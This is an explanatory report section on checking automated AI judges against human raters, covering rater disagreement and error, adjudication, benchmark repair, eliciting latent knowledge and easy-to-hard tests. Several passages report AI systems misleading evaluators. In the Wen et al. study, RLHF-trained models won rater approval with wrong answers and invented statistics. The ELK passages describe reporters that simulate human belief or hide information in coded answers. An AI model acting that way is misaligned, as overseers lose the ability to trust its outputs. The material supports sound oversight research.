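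One remedy is to report the judge's agreement with each group of raters separately. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) does this for six raters: the first author, three unpaid volunteers and two AI models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It also gives a figure for all six together, but that figure is weaker evidence that the judge agrees with people, because two of the raters are models and may share the judge's mistakes.

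When cultures differ, the gold label can depend on which culture most of the raters come from. Suppose an assistant advises a 25-year-old to move out against their parents' wishes, and 80% of raters in one country find this advice appropriate, compared with 30% in another. If four-fifths of the panel come from the first country, 70% of the panel approves and the majority label is "appropriate". If four-fifths come from the second, only 40% approves and the label becomes "inappropriate". A judge that calls the advice appropriate would agree with 80% of raters in the first country and 30% in the second, and a single agreement rate would mostly reflect how the developer recruited the panel.

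Recruiting a panel in proportion to the assistant's users makes the average rating representative, but the larger group still outvotes the smaller one on every item where they disagree. A developer who wants the assistant to adapt to each country needs a separate gold label for each. If the assistant should behave the same everywhere, the developer has to choose a rule that some users will reject, and can't use agreement statistics to decide which one.

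### Matching the spread or fixing a policy

When raters disagree for good reasons, a developer can have the automated judge predict the spread of opinion, or write a policy that settles the question and train raters to apply it.

The case for predicting the spread is strongest when the developer wants to know what people think. If 40% of readers find a comment off-putting, "40%" describes their reaction more accurately than "acceptable". The percentage is also more useful than a majority label because different forums can apply different thresholds to it. A children's forum might hide a comment if 10% of readers object, while a political forum might wait for 60%.

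When qualified raters disagree, the judge has to report the share of people who would accept a comment instead of a single verdict, and the developer has to stop using the plain agreement rate. If 60% of people accept a comment, a judge that answers "acceptable" 60% of the time will agree with a random person 52% of the time, while one that always answers "acceptable" will agree 60% of the time. The agreement rate is therefore higher for the judge that ignores the minority.

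Measuring the spread of ratings takes many raters per item. With five raters, an observed share of 40% has a margin of error of roughly 43 points either way, and with 100 raters it is still about 10. Three of the 11 tasks that Guerdan and colleagues used had 100 ratings per item, but several others had only three or eight. Some of the observed spread also comes from carelessness and misread instructions, so a judge that matches the spread will reproduce those errors too.

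A fixed policy suits decisions that should be the same for everyone. If two users post the same insult and moderators remove only one of the posts, the users have a reasonable complaint, even if the moderators' disagreement matches the public's. Clear rules also mean that fewer ratings are needed. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item on a fully specified task was as useful for picking a judge as three on an ambiguous one. Detailed criteria can also bring experts close to unanimity, as they did for the MKA benchmark.

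Agreement between raters who use the same criteria can be misleading, because it shows only that they apply the criteria the same way. Two experts may agree that a report contains a required table and still disagree about whether it needed one. The labels don't record that disagreement, because whoever wrote the criteria already decided that the table was required. Raters trained on bad criteria can agree almost perfectly with each other, and so can an automated evaluator trained on their labels.

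For moderation and similar decisions, a developer can use both methods in turn. First, untrained raters from the groups the decision affects label items to show how opinion is divided, and the people responsible for the policy use those labels to decide what it allows. Trained raters then apply the policy to the validation sample, and the judge has to match their labels. The developer can check whether the policy still has its original support by having untrained raters label a few items again from time to time.

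## What happens when the human raters are wrong?

On questions of fact, such as whether a program works, a human label is only evidence and is sometimes wrong. When a rater is wrong, a validation study counts a correct verdict from the automated judge as an error.

### The ceiling on agreement

If a rater is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no items, a perfect judge agrees with the rater on those 80 and disagrees on the other 20, so its agreement rate is 80%. A judge that gives all the same answers as the rater, including the 20 wrong ones, has an agreement rate of 100%. A judge that is also right 80% of the time, but whose errors are independent of the rater's, agrees with the rater on only 68% of items, like the pair of independent raters in the earlier example.

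Very high agreement with a rater who makes mistakes can prove that a judge makes mistakes too. Suppose the rater is wrong on 20 of 100 items. A judge that agrees with the rater on 95 items differs on only 5, so it repeats at least 15 of the mistakes and can't be more than 85% accurate. The judge's accuracy is much less certain if it agrees on 80 items. It could be perfect, or it could repeat all 20 of the rater's mistakes and add 20 of its own, which would make it 60% accurate.

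If the judge is right with probability a, the rater with probability h, and their errors are independent, then

agreement = ah + (1 − a)(1 − h)

When the human rater is right 80% of the time (h = 0.8), improving the judge from 80% to 90% accuracy raises agreement only from 68% to 74%. The agreement rate reflects less of the improvement as the rater's accuracy falls toward 50%, and none of it at h = 0.5.

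Comparing the judge with a human baseline helps if the raters' errors are independent. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time then agree with each other on 68% of items, while a perfect judge agrees with each of them on 80%, which is 12 points higher. But suppose every rater gets the same 15 items out of 100 wrong, and each makes about 5 more mistakes at random among the other 85. The raters are still 80% accurate, but they agree with each other about 91% of the time. A perfect judge still agrees with each of them only 80% of the time, so it looks 11 points worse than a person.

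Random errors also lower correlations, which statisticians call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(judge's reliability × raters' reliability)

The raters' reliability is the correlation between two raters' scores on the same items. If this is 0.64, scores that match the truth exactly will correlate with one rater's scores at √0.64, or 0.80. Averaging three raters' scores raises this ceiling to 0.92. The formula assumes that the raters' errors are random. If raters make the same errors, their scores correlate more than their accuracy warrants, and the calculated ceiling is too high.

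*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) shows how large this effect can be. In its programming experiment, students judged whether programs were correct, and their verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63. If their errors had been purely random, the highest possible correlation with their verdicts would have been √0.63, or 0.79. But true correctness, measured with an average of 34 tests per problem, correlated with the verdicts at only 0.49, while a check that ran just the two easiest tests correlated at 0.59. Measured by agreement with people, an evaluator that ran only those two tests would look better than one that ran them all. This is probably because the students checked programs in much the same way. In a pilot study, they wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

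### Raters share their mistakes

Wen and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether training on human feedback makes a model's mistakes harder to spot. They used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that score well with a reward model or another stand-in for human raters. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and another to write programs. Thirty-five people hired through the freelance site Upwork had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after training.

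| Task and training signal | Rise in human approval, in points | Raters' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs that raters accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model built for the task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

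Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, raters choosing between two answers did worse than chance. The students spent slightly longer on the programs the model wrote after training, so less effort was not the cause. Some of those programs were wrong but passed every test the students wrote, and some of the wrong answers included invented statistics that raters found convincing.

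Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that ordinary RLHF has this effect. They examined the study's code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no passages at all. The model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and had to raise its score by being persuasive. When Chandna and colleagues restored the passages and used a newer model with the general reward model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. They didn't repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, but they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short. They still consider the underlying risk plausible.

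This is a serious objection to using the study as evidence of how models usually turn out. It matters less for validating judges, because the raters did accept most of the wrong answers from the trained question-answering models. A judge that rejected those answers would have agreed less with these raters, regardless of how the models learned to write them.

Tone can also affect how many errors people see. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, told models to answer either assertively or cautiously, and had crowd workers mark errors without seeing these instructions. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves. Crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They also marked more factual errors in cautious answers than in answers written in the models' normal tone, while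 the researchers found fewer. Cautious answers tended to be shorter and so made fewer claims that could be wrong.

A judge validated on the crowd workers' labels would get a lower agreement score if it got this comparison right. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels aren't a neutral standard, but they took more care over them than crowd workers usually can. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality scores from a separate group of people. This doesn't show that tone caused the higher scores, since good answers may simply sound more assertive.

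In another part of the study, the researchers showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different question. Irrelevance doesn't make an answer's claims false, and the workers had been told to judge facts independently of the question, but they still marked these answers as less factual. A bad overall impression seems to have affected their ratings on individual criteria.

Those models are now old, and more recent evidence comes largely from medicine, where professionals check AI drafts before using them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians received 18 patient messages with drafted replies, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, physicians sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited, and 13 to 15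 physicians didn't deal with the errors adequately. Three-quarters of the participants considered the drafts safe.

Physicians were better at catching an invented procedure in *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, where five out of six deleted it and only the least experienced left it in. An audit of 50 drafts also found six omissions, which are harder to interpret because the same item was missing from 21 of the 36 notes that physicians had written by hand for the same cases. The researchers suggest that the missing details weren't critical to safety, but the physicians may also have shared a blind spot. A judge that used the physicians' notes as its reference would accept the omission either way.

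*For the record*, a review of AI-drafted clinical notes, explains that omissions are hard to catch because the reader has to notice something that isn't there. Human checking can still be very effective. The review cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people reviewed notes made with speech recognition.

People without medical training also have trouble judging wrong advice. In *But it sounded confident*, a study of medical advice from chatbots, participants largely agreed with each other about accurate advice, but their reactions to inaccurate advice ranged from strong scepticism to notable agreement, depending on the scenario. *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) reports that evaluators relied more on surface cues as tasks became denser, though the study had only three evaluators.

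None of these studies measured the error rate of raters in a validation study, who may be more alert than a busy physician answering messages. They do suggest that people make more errors on certain kinds of output, such as output that makes confident claims or omits details. Random rater errors only make a good judge look less accurate than it is, but a judge that makes the same errors as the raters can look better than a more accurate one.

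### When a judge outranks people

*Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?* (Proietti, Perrella and Navigli, 2025) tests whether automatic evaluators now agree with human judgments better than other people do. The researchers took seven test sets from 2020 to 2024 on which several people had scored the same translations. They used one set of human scores as the reference and evaluated the others against it in the same way as the automatic metrics. The reference scores came from experienced annotators who followed a detailed protocol called MQM. No rater contributed to two of the sets being compared, since this would have inflated human agreement.

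On English–German translations from 2020, human annotators who used the same protocol as the reference scored highest. The best of them ranked translation systems with 96% accuracy, compared with 87% for the metric BLEURT-0.2. On the 2023 set, the language-model metric GEMBA-MQM scored 94.5%, while three sets of human scores made with the reference protocol reached 93.5%, 93.2% and 88.9%. When the task was to rank different translations of the same text, the metric MetricX-23 scored 62.5% and the best of these three human sets scored 58.4%. On English–Spanish translations from 2024, several metrics also did better than the human scores, which were made with a simpler protocol.

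Proietti and colleagues don't conclude that metrics have reached human parity, for three reasons. The measure for ranking translations of the same text may favour metrics, because metrics give finely graded scores while people use a limited set of values. Some of the human scores may also be poor. On the 2023 English–German set, most of the human entries were statistically tied with BLEU, the word-matching metric from 2002, although that comparison used only 145 segments. Finally, the translations may have been too easy to evaluate. On one test set, a metric that considers only fluency ranked systems as well as a human entry did, which suggests that the translations differed mainly in minor points of style.

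Even on a better test, a metric could beat a person by matching the habits of the annotators who supplied the reference. If those annotators penalise awkward word order heavily, a metric that does the same will score higher than a person who cares more about meaning. Proietti and colleagues cite earlier work that achieved exceptionally high agreement by optimising a metric to match the raters themselves. A high rank therefore doesn't show whether a metric is more accurate or has just learned to predict its raters.

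Soboroff (2024) argues in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that a test against an answer key cannot show that a system is better than the key. Soboroff works at NIST, the American standards institute, which runs contests for search engines. A person reads the documents the engines found and decides which are relevant to a query, and each engine scores points for ranking the relevant documents first. A ranking that follows these decisions exactly gets the best possible score, so a better engine loses points when it finds a relevant document that the person missed or wrongly rejected.

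Soboroff directs this argument mainly at language models that write the key. They mark down better models, like the earlier judge that graded with its own answers. But he also applies it to people, since a second human assessor would disagree with the first one's key on some documents and so get less than a perfect score. He concludes that "super-human" results on such benchmarks are just measurement error. The same argument applies when developers validate a judge against human labels, because the labels are the key. A judge that matches them perfectly gets the top score, and one that is more accurate than they are can't score higher.

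A ranking can still be correct when the score is limited. In the earlier example with independent errors, the perfect judge agreed with the rater 80% of the time and the less accurate judge 68%, so the better judge still came first. Soboroff cites a 1998 study by Voorhees, which found that people's disagreements about relevance didn't change the ranking of the search engines. The ranking becomes unreliable when weaker systems make the same mistakes as the key.

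In an extreme case, published in 2001, Soboroff and colleagues labelled random documents from search engines' results as relevant, and the best engines looked like the worst. Other researchers later explained why. In one contest, an average of 11 engines had found each relevant document but only 3 had found each irrelevant one. The random draw usually picked documents that many engines had found, so the test rewarded engines for resembling the others, while the best engines had succeeded partly by finding documents that the others missed.

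A test can show that a model is better than people if those people didn't write the answer key. Soboroff's example is a standardised exam, where a model may beat most human candidates. He also quotes a finding by Thomas and colleagues that a language model's relevance labels for a commercial search engine "have proved more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". To support such a claim about an automated judge, a developer needs a reference more accurate than the raters' labels.

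### Repairing the labels

The usual way to get a better reference is to ask experts. *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018) re-examined a claim that machine translation from Chinese to English had reached human parity. Professional translators agreed with each other more than non-experts did, and saw a wider gap between the human and machine translations. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (2020) also reports that parity is harder to find when professional translators do the evaluation. An automated evaluator that detected the same differences as the professionals would therefore have agreed less with the non-experts.

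Experts can still miss errors, as the physicians did with the drafted replies. Their greater agreement doesn't prove they are right, because people with the same training may have learned the same mistakes.

A developer can also reduce raters' errors by paying for longer checks. The passages in the question-answering experiment by Wen and colleagues were about 5,000 tokens long (very roughly 3,700 words), which few people could read properly in the three minutes raters had. The reference answers came from three to five people who had no time limit. Haste probably caused much of the raters' error. But extra time helps less if raters don't know what to look for. A student who never thinks to test a program with very large numbers can spend an hour on it and still miss the bug.

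Using several raters removes random errors but not shared ones. Suppose that all raters give confident answers one point too many on a ten-point scale, and that each rater's scores also vary at random with a standard deviation of two points. Some raters' random errors are too high and others too low, so they tend to cancel in an average. The extra point is in every score, so it is also in the average. For k raters,

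expected squared error = (shared error)² + (random error)²/k

With four raters, the random part of the error falls from two points to one, and with 100 raters it falls to 0.2, but the shared part stays at one point.

A majority vote can't correct errors that all the raters share. If raters are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of nine raters is right 98% of the time. But if every rater misjudges the same 15 of every 100 items, the majority can't be right more than 85% of the time, however many raters vote. Choosing raters with different backgrounds may help more than adding similar raters, provided they don't all misjudge the same items.

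Adjudication takes less of an expert's time. The judge and the raters label the items separately, and an adjudicator, such as a senior expert, decides only the items on which they disagree. On a yes-or-no item, one of the two verdicts must be right. So if the adjudicator's decisions are correct, the judge is more accurate than the raters when the adjudicator sides with it in more than half of the disputes. This comparison doesn't require checking the other items. With 100 items and 68% agreement, there are 32 disputes, and the adjudicator would have to side with the judge in at least 23 of them to rule out luck at the usual 5% level.

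The adjudicator shouldn't know which verdict came from the automated judge, because people may defer to it. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (2026) illustrates the problem. The researchers had people compare how literal different translations were, then re-examined the cases where the annotators disagreed. The automatic measures' verdicts consistently fitted structural definitions of literalness and broke the tie "in the eyes of the annotator". The researchers concluded that the measures are probably better than people at detecting such differences consistently. They may be right, but the quoted phrase suggests that the annotator knew the measures' verdicts, and the review covered only items on which people had already disagreed.

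Adjudication also improves the labels. Suppose the judge and the rater are each right on 80 of 100 items and their errors are independent. Settling their 32 disputes correctly leaves only the 4 items on which both are wrong, so 96% of the labels are right. If the judge is also wrong on the 15 items that mislead every rater, there are only about 9 disputes, and settling them leaves about 85% of the labels right. The adjudicator should therefore also check a random sample of the items on which the judge and raters agree.

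Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, made a much larger repair to Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult questions. Outside experts reviewed each question, its answer and the worked solution, while several AI models attempted the question repeatedly to expose suspicious answers. Two independent teams of experts then proposed corrections, and a further group made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. The experts corrected another 1,143, although some of these may have had a faulty explanation rather than a wrong answer.

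Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 percentage points higher on the revised benchmark. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. So the old key had marked many answers wrong that the experts now accept. Part of the gain could come from the method. Disagreement with AI models helped to identify questions for review, so mistakes that the models shared with the key were less likely to be noticed. But the experts made the final decisions, and Zhai and colleagues limited the corrections to fields such as mathematics and physics, where others can check the result.

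The remaining 689 questions, more than a quarter of the benchmark, are still unresolved. The experts couldn't agree on some, and for others they lacked specialist knowledge or an authoritative source. Zhai and colleagues published these questions separately, with a note on why each is uncertain and what expertise might settle it.

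## Can agreement tell a judge that reports the truth from one that predicts the raters?

Experts couldn't settle 689 of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but an automated judge will still return verdicts on answers to them. A developer who relies on those verdicts assumes that if a judge agrees with people where they know the answer, it is also right where they don't. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this assumption can be false even if the people never make a mistake.

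### The diamond and the camera

Their example is a vault that guards a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's machinery while people watch through a camera. The system includes a predictor, a model that takes the video so far and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. The system searches for actions whose predicted video people would approve of. Many action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. Some might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good.

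To predict the video in such a case, the predictor has to take the tampering into account, so it contains information that people need but can't see on camera. Christiano and colleagues call this latent knowledge. They want to extract it with a reporter, an extra part of the model that has access to the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" The obvious way to train a reporter is on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, in the hope that it also answers correctly in harder ones.

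This training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator reports what a person "should believe" by finding the predictor's own information about the diamond and converting it into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, for example, the translator looks up where the diamond is and checks whether that point is inside the room. A human simulator uses only the video and the actions to work out what a person who saw them "would believe", and reports that.

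Their answers to "Is the diamond in the room?" differ in only one of these cases:

| What happens | What a person watching believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters the vault | The diamond is there | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | The diamond is gone | No | No |
| A thief hides the theft behind a picture that visibly slips | The diamond is gone | No | No |
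| A thief hides the theft behind a perfect picture | The diamond is there | No | Yes |

The training data include only cases like the first three, because people can't reliably label cases like the last. In the first three, what a person believes is also what happened, so the translator and the simulator both answer every training question correctly and get the same score. Training may therefore produce whichever is easier to learn. If people mislabel even a few training cases, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

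### What a validation sample can't show

The argument is about training, but it also applies to testing a judge. Suppose an AI agent writes 1,000 programs. For 900 of them, reviewers can tell whether the program works. The other 100 all look correct to the reviewers, but 30 have a hidden fault. One judge reports every fault, and another predicts what the reviewers would say. On a validation sample from the 900, both judges agree with the reviewers 100% of the time. On the remaining 100, the first judge rejects the 30 faulty programs, while the second accepts all 100.

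Labelling more of the 900 programs wouldn't help. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result if the judge reports the truth) / P(result if the judge predicts the raters)

Both kinds of judge were certain to match every label, so the result doesn't change the odds of which kind the developer has, whether the sample has 50 items or 50,000. If the sample also includes some of the 30 faulty programs, the judge that predicts the reviewers scores higher because it repeats their mistakes.

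Real judges make mistakes, which can help show whether they report the truth or predict the raters. A judge that is right on items the raters got wrong isn't just predicting those raters. But the developer can notice this only with more accurate labels than the raters can give.

Christiano and colleagues considered several ways to get correctly labeled cases that fool human observers. One is to have a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what really happened. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer would get these cases wrong. But a reporter could instead simulate an ideal observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of. It would get these cases right but still miss a trick that depends on physics no person understands. AI assistants could teach people enough to recognize more tricks, but some might still escape them, since training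 a model to predict something may take much less computing power than training one to explain it.

### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Even if labels can't separate the two reporters, training might favour the translator for some other reason. Christiano and colleagues looked for such a reason, and rejected each idea once they could describe a plausible case in which it would fail. Their report presents the approach of the Alignment Research Center, which then offered prizes for new ideas and paid out $274,000. The center's *ELK prize results* lists the main families among the 197 proposals, with a counterexample to each family.

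A penalty on complexity favours a translator over a human simulator only until the predictor becomes large enough. The simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason about the world, but that model stays the same size however large the predictor becomes. The translator needs only a mapping between the predictor's concepts and people's, and the size of that mapping depends on the predictor. If the predictor represents the world as atoms or fields, the rules for converting this into "there are three people in the room" could be very long. A penalty on computing time is more promising, because the translator can reuse work the predictor has already done. It still fails if working out what people would believe takes little enough computation.

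Another idea is to require a reporter's answers to be consistent. Suppose two videos are nearly identical, but the tampering is visible in only one. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that one looks suspicious. But a reporter could work out which answers would pass the consistency checks and give those. Christiano and colleagues suspect that such a strategy always exists, since several different stories can each be consistent, but they describe their argument as "very far from watertight". Training several reporters and keeping those that agree doesn't help either if they all simulate the same people.

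Choosing labels for their consistency has worked well in some experiments. The method in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) uses no human labels. It searches for a set of labels that fit together logically and that the model can predict from one another. On three tasks, training on these labels worked as well as training on gold labels. But Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, found that related methods can pick out the wrong property. They used political statements that had one label for accuracy and an unrelated one for political leaning, which is also a consistent way to sort them. When asked about accuracy, nearly all the methods gave answers that matched political leaning better.

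A third idea is to reward the reporter when its answers are useful to another AI system, for example one that has to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. This would favor the translator, because its answers contain real information about that state, while the simulator's add little to what the video shows. But a reporter could send the information in code, for instance by using "yes" and "yes, it is" to mean different things. Restricting it to fixed answers prevents this, but it could still encode information in made-up answers to questions that people can't check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon or, sometimes, whether someone has tampered with the camera. Rewarding usefulness to people fails because the simulator describes a world that works as people expect, which makes its answers especially helpful to people trying to predict the video.

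Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) have since built something close to this. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, they trained one model to describe another model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) in English, and a third to rebuild the activations from the description. The descriptions helped Anthropic's researchers find hidden problems in its models, but often got details wrong. The researchers think enough training would probably produce a hidden code in the descriptions, though they didn't see one in their main runs.

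A good reconstruction doesn't require true descriptions. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* describes an experiment that started training from deliberately false descriptions. Although 99.3% of the finished system's claims were implausible, it recovered 68% of the variation in the activations, compared with 70% for a normally trained system. Only 7.6% of the normally trained system's claims were plausible. Both systems were built on a small model, and Anthropic's larger system does considerably better.

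Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader can tell true accounts from false ones. If the meanings of words were swapped throughout the descriptions, so that "safe" meant "stolen" and the reverse, and the rebuilding model learned the swap, the score would stay the same but a human reader would believe the opposite of the truth. Denamganaï also had a language model pick the true account of a conversation from closely matched false ones. When the model read the descriptions, it closed only 12% of the gap between uninformed and perfect performance for one system and about 25% for another, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the conversation itself.

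It might also help to tell the model how good each evaluator is, then ask it to answer for a better one. According to the prize results, the model could learn to simulate a more careful person who still misses some tampering, or behave unpredictably when asked to answer for an evaluator unlike any in training. Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, tried a simple version in which a model checked users' one-digit additions. The training reward favoured agreement with the user to varying degrees, and each prompt stated how easily the evaluator could be swayed. When the researchers specified a strict evaluator, the model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after training without these descriptions. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%.

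Those averages combine six training runs that worked well with three that failed. Harris and colleagues could tell which runs had failed because they knew the correct sums. A developer who used the method on questions nobody can answer could not check the runs this way.

### Is the worst case likely?

A counterexample shows that a method can fail, but not how likely it is to fail. Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy cases would learn to translate, since the predictor already represents the situation. They study the worst case because a method that works on today's models might stop working soon after models surpass people, with little warning. Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution to the worst case exists. The likely case matters more to a developer choosing a judge now, but the counterexamples still help identify when trust is riskiest,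 since most of them depend on a model whose internal picture of the world is far more complicated than ours.

The argument doesn't require a judge that wants to please people, though the name "human simulator" can also suggest one. A reporter might ignore the predictor and reason about the video using roughly the concepts a person would use. It would be right wherever that reasoning is good enough and wrong beyond that point. An automated judge could fail in the same way if it learned to check programs much as a reviewer does and then met a fault that such checks don't find. Training it not to flatter people wouldn't fix this, because the judge lacks a skill. Its errors on hard items also needn't match what people believe, so a test for flattery could miss them.

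The answer therefore depends partly on how far a skill learned on easy items extends to hard ones. Researchers can test that by training a judge on easy items and checking it on harder ones whose answers they already know.

### Tests from easy to hard

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test on models trained to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to recover the right answer anyway. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random true item above a random false one, where 0.5 is guessing. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those it was trained on. This is encouraging, although the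 researchers had created the falsehoods themselves, with an obvious trigger.

Results from 2025 and 2026 are mixed. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on simple factual statements generally did better on the MMLU exam than probes trained on MMLU questions, in the one model tested. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) had less success training whole models in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They sorted the questions in six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time, and tested them on the others. Training helped less as the gap between levels widened, and models sometimes did worse than with no training.

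Kordi and colleagues measured the difficulty of items by how thousands of language models had performed on them, and found little relation to most human measures of difficulty, such as school grade. The items people can label may therefore not be the ones that are easy for a judge. But the study tested how well fairly small models answer questions. A model that already has the relevant knowledge and only has to report it might do better.

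Canavan and colleagues tested that kind of reporting with a probe trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger. They used it to distinguish malicious from harmless sequences of computer commands. How well this method works can depend on the model. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on Llama 3.1 70B, despite the unrelated training, but only 0.67 on the smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

To test whether the methods would copy another opinion, the researchers also gave the smaller model pairs of solutions to maths problems, with a note that some character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. Most of the methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than five points, and a change of tense by less than two. A stated belief thus reduced accuracy much more than a change in style did, and being swayed by stated beliefs is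 the kind of error a human simulator would make. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no agreed answer, as about the maths.

A model may still represent truth and popular belief separately. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that, in a model's activations, the signal for what people of a past era believed was almost unrelated to the signal for truth. If that holds generally, a probe could in principle read one without the other. But the truth signal comes from probes trained on plain factual statements, and the researchers warn that it may reflect how likely a statement sounds rather than what the model believes.

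*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that if skills carried over predictably from easy to hard tasks, developers wouldn't need to evaluate the hard ones. The experiments so far don't show that they do. The experiments also required someone to know the answers to the hard items, so a judge that predicts a careful expert would pass these tests but could still fail on items the expert gets wrong. Canavan and colleagues warn that such failures may stay hidden until they do serious damage.

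The most informative test items with known answers are those that fool ordinary raters. Suppose a developer collects 50 programs that reviewers approved but that later failed in use. A judge that predicts the reviewers' verdicts would approve nearly all of them. If a judge rejects 45, and doesn't reject sound programs at a similar rate, it is clearly not just predicting those reviewers. But it might be predicting what a better reviewer would say. These 50 programs can't rule that out, because people eventually found a fault in each one.

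## How can a judge be checked where people cannot label the answers?

When people can't reliably label a system's answers, a developer can check the judge against other evidence, such as an exam's answer key, a database record of what an agent did, or the known location of a fault the developer planted. Specialists who don't know the right answer may still be able to rule out a wrong one, and AI assistance may help people judge answers they couldn't judge alone. A developer can also estimate the accuracy of several judges from how often they agree with each other. All of these methods still need human judgment, but often at a stage where it is easier to give.

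### Answer keys and proof checkers

*JudgeBench*, on which Norman and colleagues compared judges by correctness, takes its labels from answer keys and automatic tests. Its creators collected difficult exam questions, logic puzzles, competition mathematics and programming problems, and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right on some attempts and wrong on others, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. Both answers in each of the 350 pairs come from the same model, so writing style gives the judge little help. Nobody had to label the pairs one by one, although the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove answers that the automatic check had rejected only because of their format.

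The researchers showed every pair in both orders and counted a judge as wrong if its verdict changed. GPT-4o scored 56.6%, and the best model, o3-mini, scored 80.9%. In spring 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96.4% in tests by Norman and colleagues. Those tests used one verdict per pair, and GPT-4o scored ten points higher in them than in the original tests, so easier scoring probably explains part of the rise.

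*JudgeBench* also tested four models on solving the questions, and a model's accuracy as a judge was usually close to its accuracy as a solver. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, scored 64.3% as a judge and 64.6% as a solver. The two accuracies differed more within single subjects. Claude solved 88.1% of the programming problems but picked the correct program in only 64.3% of the pairs, while GPT-4o solved 58.9% of the mathematics problems and judged 75.0% of the mathematics pairs correctly. Checking an answer is therefore not always easier than producing one. This matters because a judge that is no better at judging than the evaluated system is at the task can at best halve the human labelling needed.

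A judge may also do worse on its own mistakes than on those of other models. When the researchers rebuilt the pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers, Claude's score as a judge fell from 64.3% to 44.8%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6% to 53.9%. A developer who plans to have a model grade its own outputs, or those of a closely related model, should test it on mistakes from that model family.

People still wrote the questions and the answer keys, and keys can be wrong, as the revision of Humanity's Last Exam showed. People can also write a key only for questions that somebody could answer. A high score on such questions supports trusting the judge on harder ones only if its skill carries over to them.

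A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, even if the proof is too long for people to read. A developer can test a judge by having it grade ordinary written proofs and comparing its verdicts with the checker's verdicts on formal versions of the same proofs. People then have to confirm that the formal theorem means the same as the original question, because a system could otherwise get credit for proving something easier. If the formal version fails, the written proof may still be right, since the mistake could be in the translation.

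### Recorded outcomes

AI agents often leave a record of what they did, and a developer can check the record without reading the conversation. Im (2026) tested judges this way in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, using tau2-bench, a benchmark that simulates customer service for an airline and a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, reads and changes a database, and must follow a written policy. Each task specifies the correct final state of the database and the actions required to reach it.

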